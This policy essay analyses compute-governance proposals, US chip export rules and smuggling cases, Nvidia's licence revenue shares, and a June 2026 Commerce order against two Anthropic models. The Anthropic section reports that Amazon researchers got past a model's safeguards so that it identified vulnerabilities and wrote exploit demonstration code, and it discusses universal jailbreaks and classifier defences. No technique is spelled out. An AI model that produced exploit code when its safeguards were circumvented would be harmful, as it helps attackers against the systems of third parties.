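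The comparison with drug control is less reassuring than Alexander suggests. American pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database, so the system records patients as well as manufacturers, and he says it is extremely burdensome for patients and their doctors. He also acknowledges that drug bans can lead to raids and smuggling. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already reached China illegally despite chip controls. A treaty would make unregistered chips more valuable to anyone determined to train a banned model.

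Alexander also argues that ordinary devices pose little threat. According to Plan A, training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and the largest successful decentralised run, which used AI chips in different places, reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. These figures are reassuring about Plan A, but less so about the MIRI draft. If a frontier run takes $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, 0.1% of it is $5 \times 10^{23}$, which is half the level at which the draft bans training and fifty times the level at which it requires approval, so developers have already used scattered chips for runs that the draft would place under inspection.

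Under Plan A, governments might cap production of phones and computers through tradable permits, or require chips that can't train AI, if production were on course to reach about twice its current level. Alexander doesn't expect production to grow that much until the mid-2030s unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Plan A would also ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, though officials wouldn't search anyone's computer for old ones. Alexander considers the ban a real loss of freedom, even if companies might by then have stopped giving such expensive models away.

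To offset that drawback, Plan A would make companies publish the research behind their models, so that others with enough chips could build comparable ones. The MIRI draft would ban publishing much of the same research. Open research spreads power among more developers, but it also helps small clusters catch up. A treaty meant to leave small owners alone therefore cannot both spread power this way and keep small clusters from catching up.

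### Whether governments would face the same inspections

Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* called for a falling limit on training compute with "no exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries". On paper, the MIRI draft makes no such exceptions either. Its training bans apply to governments as well as companies, and military data centres count towards the cluster limit. If inspectors can't verify what a facility's chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

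In practice, the draft would treat governments more gently, with more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sites that matter to national security. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may otherwise refuse to take part, but admit that unequal checks could hurt the treaty if countries see them as unfair. The blogger segyges, in *Some rough notes on AI policy*, thinks the public will accept limits on training only if they are even-handed. A university could fairly complain if it had to move its servers while a nearby air base kept its own.

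The rules for surprise inspections favour the two leading governments more clearly. Such an inspection requires consensus on the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The draft doesn't make a member abstain when the suspected site is its own, so either country could block an inspection on its territory. Other countries, such as France or India, could do this only if they joined the council. An inspected country must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 surprise inspections a year.

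Even after a veto, each of the two governments would still investigate the other with its own spies and satellites. The technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. A country that refused an inspection would look guilty and might face sanctions or, as a last resort, an attack on its data centre. MIRI argues elsewhere that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud access could also restrain countries that never signed.

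These measures would probably expose a secret project with 100,000 chips, but a much smaller one could still break the ban. The paper estimates that 1,000 H100s could reach $10^{24}$ operations in 12 days, and it describes the difficulty of finding a cluster that size as uncertain. The chips would draw about 0.7 megawatts, which a military base could supply without attracting much notice. One such run is unlikely to produce a superintelligence, but a low limit makes small violations hard to detect, whether by states or by citizens.

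Defenders of the draft must assume that the research ban works, because otherwise the chip limit will have to fall until it reaches home computers. They must also assume that America and China fear superintelligence enough to inspect each other seriously, and that neither will use its new powers against citizens for other purposes. Critics must assume that at least one of these conditions will fail. Their complaint about small owners holds even if every government is honest, because enforcing the limit would still require finding people with as few as 17 chips. Their claim that the powerful would escape assumes that governments value secret AI projects more than the assurance that their rivals have none.

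Critics compare the treaty with today, when nobody inspects a university's servers for forbidden training, while Scher and colleagues compare it with a future in which a company builds superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people control it. Scher and colleagues conclude that the treaty carries less risk of authoritarian rule. But that future requires someone to control a superintelligence, which they think developers are not on track to do. Their case for inspecting small clusters therefore depends mainly on the danger of extinction, and a reader who puts that danger at one in ten will find the inspections much easier to justify than one who puts it at one in a thousand.

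## Chip export rules and the government's share of sales

The United States already limits who abroad may own advanced AI chips, without a treaty. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled chip exports to most of the world by quantity. Small orders would have needed no licence, larger ones would have counted against a national cap, and companies that wanted hundreds of thousands of chips could have applied for a special status.

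Chinese firms were already renting the chips they couldn't buy. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the new rule, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, was a top customer of several American cloud providers. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

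### Allowances for small orders, countries and approved operators

The rule required a licence to export advanced data-centre chips to any country, but relaxed this requirement for some destinations. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) counts 19 low-risk destinations, including the United States, that could buy almost freely, and 25 embargoed ones, including China, that could buy practically nothing. All other countries were in a middle tier, where the limit depended on the quantity and the buyer. A separate exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres exempted gaming cards from most of these limits.

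The limits in the table come from the text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). They use total processing performance (TPP), the same measure as the November 2026 rule. One H100 is about 15,800 TPP by National Law Review's conversion.

| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any company or institution placing small orders | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year | Signed statement, no licence |
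| All ordinary licence holders in one country together | 790 million for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | Licence for each sale |
| One approved "national" operator, per country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Security standards and customer lists |
| One approved "universal" operator | 7% of its own chips per country, 25% in all such countries | Depends on the company | Security standards and headquarters in a low-risk country |

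Almost any university or start-up could have stayed within the small-order allowance of 1,700 H100s. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, that many chips cost $53 million, and in a year they could perform about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, twice the European threshold. The seller had to send BIS the buyer's statement within 30 days of exporting the chips, and to notify BIS before any shipment that reached about 200 H100s.

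BIS would have counted purchases by all companies with the same ultimate parent toward one allowance. A firm therefore couldn't have multiplied its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries, but it could have by using shell companies that concealed their owner. Thirty shell companies could have bought 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than a country's three-year cap.

Medium-sized buyers had a harder time under that cap. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that every middle-tier country got the same allocation, so India's was no larger than Iceland's. A government could at most double its country's allocation by giving Washington assurances. BIS would generally approve applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. Applicants also needed a purchase order or similar contract. A firm that wanted 3,000 H100s in 2027 could therefore be refused because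 another firm in the same country had ordered 40,000 in 2025.

Approved operators didn't have to compete for a share of the cap. By 2027, one national operator could have installed 320,000 H100s in a country, more than six times what all the ordinary licence holders there could buy together. The universal status was more useful to bigger companies, since the limits were percentages of a company's own chips. An operator with a million H100s could put 70,000 of them in a single middle-tier country, while one with 20,000 could put only 1,400 there, less than one year's small-order allowance.

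The same percentages also constrained the largest companies. American universal operators had to keep at least half their advanced chips in the United States, because the government wanted the computers that train frontier models to stay there and in allied countries. All approved operators had to meet federal standards for highly sensitive systems, pay an accredited assessor to certify this every year, and remove certain Chinese equipment from their supply chains. Much of this costs about the same whatever the size of the company. National operators, unlike universal operators, also had to give BIS a list of their customers twice a year.

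The rule also required a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with $10^{26}$ operations or more. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), this excluded open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The threshold would therefore have risen automatically as open models improved. The European threshold and those of the American states have no such mechanism. Officials later applied export powers to finished models quite differently, in a June 2026 order against two Anthropic models.

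### From published caps to case-by-case decisions

The Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Officials claimed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation". They also objected to the burden on companies and the harm to diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

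The diplomatic complaint had some basis, since only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured tier. Nvidia and Oracle, which wanted to sell chips and cloud services abroad, opposed the rule, while Anthropic, which trains models and competes with Chinese developers, supported it.

Negotiated deals partly replaced the published caps. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the United States had a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Diffusion Rule would have limited ordinary buyers in that country to a total of 50,000 H100s over three years. Any company can plan around a published cap, but it may need access to officials to find out what they are willing to negotiate.

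BIS kept its older controls and issued guidance in May 2025, but went 18 months without publishing a replacement for the Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule on remote access then formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule also removed the exception for small orders and the status for approved data-centre operators.

The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their supplier sends BIS monthly reports, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Malaysian start-up therefore needs a licence for a single server of eight H100s, while a large American technology company can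 fill a data centre in Malaysia without one. Under the Diffusion Rule, the start-up could have bought 1,700 H100s a year by signing a statement.

Well-connected companies may also benefit from the less public parts of the new system. Holland & Knight describe a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates that exempts transactions involving only preapproved entities. BIS can also tell individual companies by letter that they need a licence for a particular customer or destination, so companies may not know what restrictions their competitors face.

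BIS's power to regulate rentals is also still in doubt. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS guidance that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to" the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. If a court holds BIS to that reading, it could strike down some of the limits on renting but keep the limits on physical exports.

### Who prosecutors have charged

Smugglers moved chips to China throughout this period, and American prosecutors brought their first large cases in late 2025. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four cases with the same basic method. A front company buys the chips, false papers name another buyer, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the chips on to China.

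The largest case involves Supermicro, a major American server maker. According to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*, prosecutors accuse a senior vice president who sat on its board, an employee in Taiwan and a contractor of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a pass-through company, which diverted over $510 million worth to China. Once the real servers had gone, the defendants allegedly put dummy servers in Supermicro boxes to deceive inspectors. Supermicro said the alleged conduct violated its policies.

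On October 1, 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that the alleged buyers included the Chinese government, and mentions a separate case in Taiwan. The only prison sentence in the table is one year, reported in Clough's *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026).

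For comparison, the table includes one large supplier, Cadence, a leading maker of chip-design software. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that Cadence would plead guilty over sales to a Chinese military university. The case involved design tools rather than smuggled AI chips.

| Defendants | Kind | Quantity alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese national in California | Individual | AI chips | One year and one day in prison, June 2026 |
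| Four people linked to Janford Realtor, Florida | Shell company and a vendor | 400 A100s, with a further 50 H200s in dispute | Charged, November 2025 |
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global, Texas | Shell company | 160 million dollars of H100s and H200s, including attempts | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Greg Lui of Earthmade Computer, California | Owner of a server company | Over 300 million dollars of servers | Arrested, October 2026 |
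| Nine people in Taiwan | Individuals | Nvidia B300 chips | Indicted, September 2026 |
| Three people from Supermicro | Server maker's staff | 510 million dollars of servers | Two arrested, one a fugitive; company not charged |
| Cadence | Large supplier | Chip-design tools | Guilty plea and over 140 million dollars, July 2025 |

Sources disagree on whether the 50 H200s in the Janford case reached China. Dennis writes that agents stopped them, but Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, reports that they arrived. Hart (2026), in *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges*, mentions that the Supermicro contractor was convicted, but this remains unconfirmed.

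### Whether penalties follow size or weakness

These cases are too few to show whether penalties depend on the size of the violation or on how few resources the violator has. Testing this would require comparing the sentences that people with different resources received for similar violations, and the table includes only one sentence. The maximum penalty doesn't help either, because the same law allows up to 20 years in prison whether the chips are worth $4 million or $500 million.

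The charges against a Supermicro executive and board member show that prosecutors will pursue someone important. Companies have fared better than people, partly because a company can't be imprisoned. Cadence paid about 3% of its 2024 revenue and stayed in business. If a jury convicts the Supermicro executive, his sentence will allow a fairer comparison with the owners of shell companies.

The law may protect large suppliers more than any favouritism does. Prosecutors generally have to prove that a defendant knew about the illegal export. A forged invoice is evidence that a smuggler knew, but a chipmaker several sales away can say that it didn't. Nvidia's spokesman told reporters that the company tracks sales carefully and provides no support or repairs for restricted products. The lack of charges against Nvidia isn't evidence of leniency unless someone can show that the company knew about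 illegal exports.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the government had wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a restricted list. If officials held off, an outsider would need to know why before calling the delay favouritism. The officials might have lacked evidence or been protecting an investigation.

We can also learn little about smuggling as a whole from these cases. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At $31,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth about $4.3 billion. Dennis's four cases add up to $974 million over roughly three years, and that total mixes completed exports, attempted exports and wire payments.

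BIS had roughly 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million in 2025 to run all American export controls, not only those on chips. Grunewald and Fist pointed out that a single export-control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. With so few people, officials depend heavily on tips, bank records and mistakes by smugglers, so the defendants they find may be the careless ones.

### Nvidia's licences and the 25% duty

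While prosecutors pursued smugglers, the White House negotiated with Nvidia over legal sales to China. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) links these controls to a $5.5 billion charge in Nvidia's accounts.

In July officials told Nvidia they would grant the licences, but they issued none until its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in early August. Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Trump said publicly that he had asked for 20% in return for his approval and that Huang had bargained him down.

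The agreement raised very little money, if any. Nvidia told investors later in August that officials expected the 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025. Even if all of those sales had been in China, the government's share would have been about $7.5 million.

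On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, the investigation behind the Hao Global case, on the same day, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). The chips Hsu had pleaded guilty to smuggling included H200s.

The published rule followed in January 2026. Officials would consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States, and Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers. Exports to China couldn't exceed half the quantity a company shipped to American customers for domestic use. This cap favours large suppliers, since a chipmaker with few American sales could export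 very little.

The government's share rose to 25% and took the form of an import duty. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, Nvidia ships them to the United States for inspection, the government collects the duty there, and the chips then continue to China.

By May 2026, the Commerce Department had reportedly approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each (Reuters, cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so each company could buy one and a half times as much computing power as the Diffusion Rule had allocated to all ordinary licence holders in India for three years.

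Nvidia had a licence to export a small number of H200 chips to China in February but no revenue from it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*, and it still hadn't delivered any of the approved chips in May. In the quarter ending on October 25, 2026, it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, but around 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't let them into mainland China.

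Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped the shipments and gave no reason. Its board had removed Huang the week before, and it formed a committee on national security and export controls the same day (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). The halt was Nvidia's decision, and there is no sign that Washington had revoked the licences.

### The defence and the legal objections

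Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese developers who can buy a good Nvidia chip will keep writing software for it and buy less from Chinese rivals such as Huawei. Officials still refused to license Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, hoping to keep the American lead. On this view, the security case depends on which chips are sold, and the government's 25% share of sales is an added benefit for taxpayers.

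The best objection is that a 25% payment to the Treasury doesn't undo the harm if the H200 would substantially help the Chinese military, and if it wouldn't, the government has no security reason to withhold the licence. A defender could compare the duty to a tobacco tax, which discourages a harmful purchase without banning it. But the Treasury can spend tobacco revenue on hospitals, and it is less clear what it could buy to offset a rival's stronger army.

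The original 15% also faces two legal objections. First, the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it was based on the value of their cargo and not on the services they used, and a percentage of revenue is open to the same objection. Second, the 2018 law that gives BIS its powers prohibits fees for considering a licence application. The government could reply that Nvidia agreed to pay voluntarily, but the payment looks less voluntary because Nvidia needed a licence from the government.

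The import duty on the H200 avoids much of this difficulty, because Congress can authorise taxes on imports. According to Engadget, the government can legally take its 25% because the chips pass through American territory. A court might still ask whether a duty on chips that enter the country only to leave again is really an export tax. Someone would have to sue first, and Nvidia, which has the clearest right to do so, may be reluctant because it wanted the licences.

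### How a share of sales changes the licensor's incentives

Suppose an official would normally approve a sale if its benefits to the country, $B$, exceeded its harm, $H$. If the government receives a share $s$ of the revenue $R$, and the official counts this as a benefit, the test becomes

$$B + sR > H.$$

If the government takes 25% of a $1 billion sale, the official would now approve a licence whose harms exceed its benefits by up to $250 million under the original test. The effect grows with the size of the sale. A $20 million order brings in only $5 million, so an understaffed office has a reason to process the larger company's application first.

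A revenue share also gives the government a financial reason not to punish a large exporter, because it loses the payments if it suspends the exporter's licences. But it has a financial reason to catch smugglers, who pay no duty and whose chips may replace licensed ones on which it would collect duty. The 25% share could therefore make the government more lenient towards licensed sellers and harsher towards smugglers' shell companies, even if nobody involved is corrupt.

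The strength of this incentive depends on who makes the decision. If the duty applied to the full $2.4 billion of sales, it raised $600 million in a quarter. That is three times BIS's annual budget, but the money goes to the Treasury, so BIS officials don't gain from it directly. It is also trivial for the federal government, which collects about $5 trillion a year. The amount matters more to a president who wants to show he struck a good deal, and The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) credits Trump and Huang personally with arranging this deal.

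### Evidence that money changed a decision

A financial stake gives an enforcer a motive, but showing that the motive affected a decision requires other evidence. For the H20, the strongest evidence is that Trump described the payment as a condition of his approval, though he had an obvious reason to exaggerate his skill as a negotiator. Officials had said in July that they would grant the licences, before anyone announced a payment, so the 15% share doesn't explain the change of policy, but it may explain when the licences arrived.

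The evidence on the H200 is mixed. Trump again announced the payment together with the permission, which suggests that he saw them as one bargain. But Nvidia had also pushed for permission to sell Blackwell chips. The administration never agreed, even though those sales would probably have raised far more money, so revenue can't have been its only concern.

The November 2026 rule on remote access fits either explanation. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, although Nvidia expected no effect because other customers were waiting for the chips. A government that would impose such a rule doesn't seem captured by Nvidia. But a Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia has more reason to buy licensed H200s, and Washington collects 25% of those sales. No public evidence shows that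 officials considered this effect.

The government's stake in Intel is larger and more lasting. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the struggling American chipmaker for $8.9 billion, mostly by exchanging grants that Congress had already funded for shares. It got no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China, but he praised Tan after they met.

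The Commerce Department negotiated the investment and, through BIS, also decides on export licences for Intel and its competitors. Because the government profits if Intel's shares rise, this is a conflict of interest even if no official has acted on it. Refusing a competitor's licence or treating Intel's own sales leniently could help Intel.

Nvidia's investment in Intel shows how hard it is to go further. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to buy $5 billion of Intel shares. Intel's share price rose by nearly a quarter that day, adding more than $2 billion to the value of the government's stake. Less than three months later, Trump approved the H200 sales. Huang said the administration had played no part in the investment, and the timing alone doesn't prove him wrong. AMD hadn't bought a stake in Intel, yet its comparable chip, the MI325X, became eligible for licences for export to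 China under the same January 2026 rule as the H200.

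## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied the export powers it uses for chips to two finished AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, barring foreigners from using them. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that developed the models, switched both off for everyone within hours.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. They were the same model underneath, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Anthropic offered Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. American and British officials had reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a policy institute.

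Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government.

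Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", with criminal and civil penalties for violations. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) says Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes, but Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

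Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that BIS also sends to individual chip exporters. Officials can send one without publishing a rule or asking for comments. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through the interagency review that licence applications receive, and that the law didn't require that review (S&P Global (2026)).

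### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The order targeted one developer and two of its models, but it restricted use by most of the world's population, regardless of the user's size or purpose.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* defines a "foreign person" as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation not incorporated there. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, specifies that the exception for residents covers lawful permanent residents. So a French engineer in Ohio with a green card could have kept using Fable, but a French colleague on a temporary visa could not. An AI company usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, none of which reveals immigration status. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

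Even a good check would have left the company exposed. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose that 100 million of them tried to log in after the order, and half were foreign persons. A check that wrongly admitted one foreign person in a thousand would have let in

$$0.001 \times 50{,}000{,}000 = 50{,}000$$

people, and each might have counted as a violation. A complete shutdown was the only quick way to be sure of complying. It also made the order far more conspicuous, and Reddie suggests that it may have served a political purpose for Anthropic too.

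The order's breadth also depended on what Commerce counted as the export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities:

- If the export is the model's weights, a control would affect few ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly.
- If the export is a dangerous answer, such as instructions for a cyberattack, Anthropic could comply by blocking those answers.
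- If the export is any access to the running model, every foreign user needs a licence, even to ask for a recipe.

Lutnick's wording fits the third reading, which has the weakest legal support. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which say that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Commerce could argue that access amounts to a transfer because a user can distil the model from its answers. The counterargument in Harvard Law Review is that people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

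### How dangerous was the flaw?

Lutnick justified the order by saying that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He didn't explain how in the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI official who still advises President Trump, gave a fuller account. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and imposed the order only after the company refused. Sacks said the flaw made a "cyber weapon" operable.

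Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the technique had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. The statement didn't mention that the technique had also produced code for exploiting one of them, which the company acknowledged on June 30. By then it had tested other models, and it said that all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, barring foreigners from Fable didn't stop them from getting anything in the Amazon report.

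Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. But Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026)). Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, considered both its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that assessing models was CAISI's job.

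The government has a better argument that doesn't depend on this technique. Only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and someone had found a gap in them within three days. Officials couldn't know how wide the next gap would be, and Anthropic had conceded that a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks, would probably appear eventually.

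That argument would justify caution about any comparably strong model, but the government applied it to only one company. The Information reported, according to Digital Today, that the government had no plan to extend the controls to others. On June 22, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI updated its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. OpenAI also expanded its partnerships in Europe, Asia and elsewhere. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) could not establish why the government let only one of the companies proceed. The argument about gaps in safeguards also does little to explain why the order covered Mythos, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected partners.

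Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, said he couldn't tell whether the June order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

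If Sacks's account is right, some of the difference in treatment came from Anthropic's refusal to cooperate rather than from a grudge. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, but it does show that a developer can be large without being well-connected, since investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion a month before.

### Narrower checks and what they would ask of users

A location check would have been the easiest alternative, because an internet address shows roughly where a user is without the user having to do anything. It couldn't have satisfied Lutnick's order, which also covered foreigners inside the United States. But it would have suited an order limited to the countries named in the military-intelligence rule he cited, which include China, Russia and Venezuela. Such an order would not have affected users in Canada or Germany. It would have worked mainly against careless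 spies, since a competent one can rent a server in another country.

Anthropic could also have asked users to declare their citizenship. This would have taken honest users a few seconds, but foreign spies would have lied, so it would have done more to protect the company from blame than to prevent attacks.

Checking documents would have been more reliable but much more intrusive. Users would have had to upload a passport, birth certificate or residence card, since a driving licence doesn't prove citizenship. At the $20 per check assumed earlier for cloud customers, checking 100 million people would have cost $2 billion. Anthropic would have held identity papers for a vast number of people not suspected of anything, and would still have had to turn away every foreigner.

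Business customers are another difficulty, because the person using the model often has no account with Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool and automated system that might send requests to the models, and every foreign employee or contractor who could use them. A large bank can give this job to its compliance department, but a five-person start-up that has built an app on Fable would have to do it without one, and might have to ask its customers for proof of nationality before passing on their questions.

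The dispute ended with a check on requests instead of people. Anthropic already used classifiers, small AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests. It trained a new one on the technique in Amazon's report and says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Users don't have to prove their nationality, and the classifier works against American criminals as well as foreign spies.

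This check still produces false alarms for ordinary users. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. If users sent 10 million such requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocked an extra 0.5%, 50,000 harmless requests a day would go to the weaker model. A large security firm with access to Mythos could avoid many of these blocks, an option independent programmers wouldn't have.

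Commerce could have first ordered Anthropic to block the technique within a set number of days, and imposed the ban only if it failed. For future cases, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary control on any model that has them. All developers would then know which features trigger the control, although this wouldn't by itself solve the problem of checking nationality.

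### Who got access back first

The first users to regain access worked for large organisations. On June 26, Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for "certain trusted partners" listed in an annex to his letter. More than 100 companies and institutions qualified, including many in the Fortune 500, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

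| Date | Who regained access | Model |
|---|---|---|
| June 26 | Over 100 listed American organisations and their foreign staff; Anthropic's own foreign staff | Mythos 5 |
| July 1 | Users worldwide on Anthropic's own services | Fable 5 |
| Soon after July 1 | Customers who reach the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Fable 5 |
| Still under discussion on June 30 | Other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad | Mythos 5 |

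The more dangerous model therefore came back before the safer one. This made some sense for security, because hospitals, banks and power companies could use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. But the exemption also dropped the nationality test for employees of listed organisations. A Chinese citizen at a listed bank could use Mythos 5 before an American without such an employer could use even Fable.

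Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on June 30. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model. But that same day Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos to more of its partners, so those partners were waiting for an informal agreement after the legal restriction had ended.

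As the dispute ended, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government research. Nobody has shown that Commerce imposed the order to get these things, and Anthropic was already cooperating on some of them. Still, the dispute left the government with more influence over future releases. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility from the administration could have hindered the sale.

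### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

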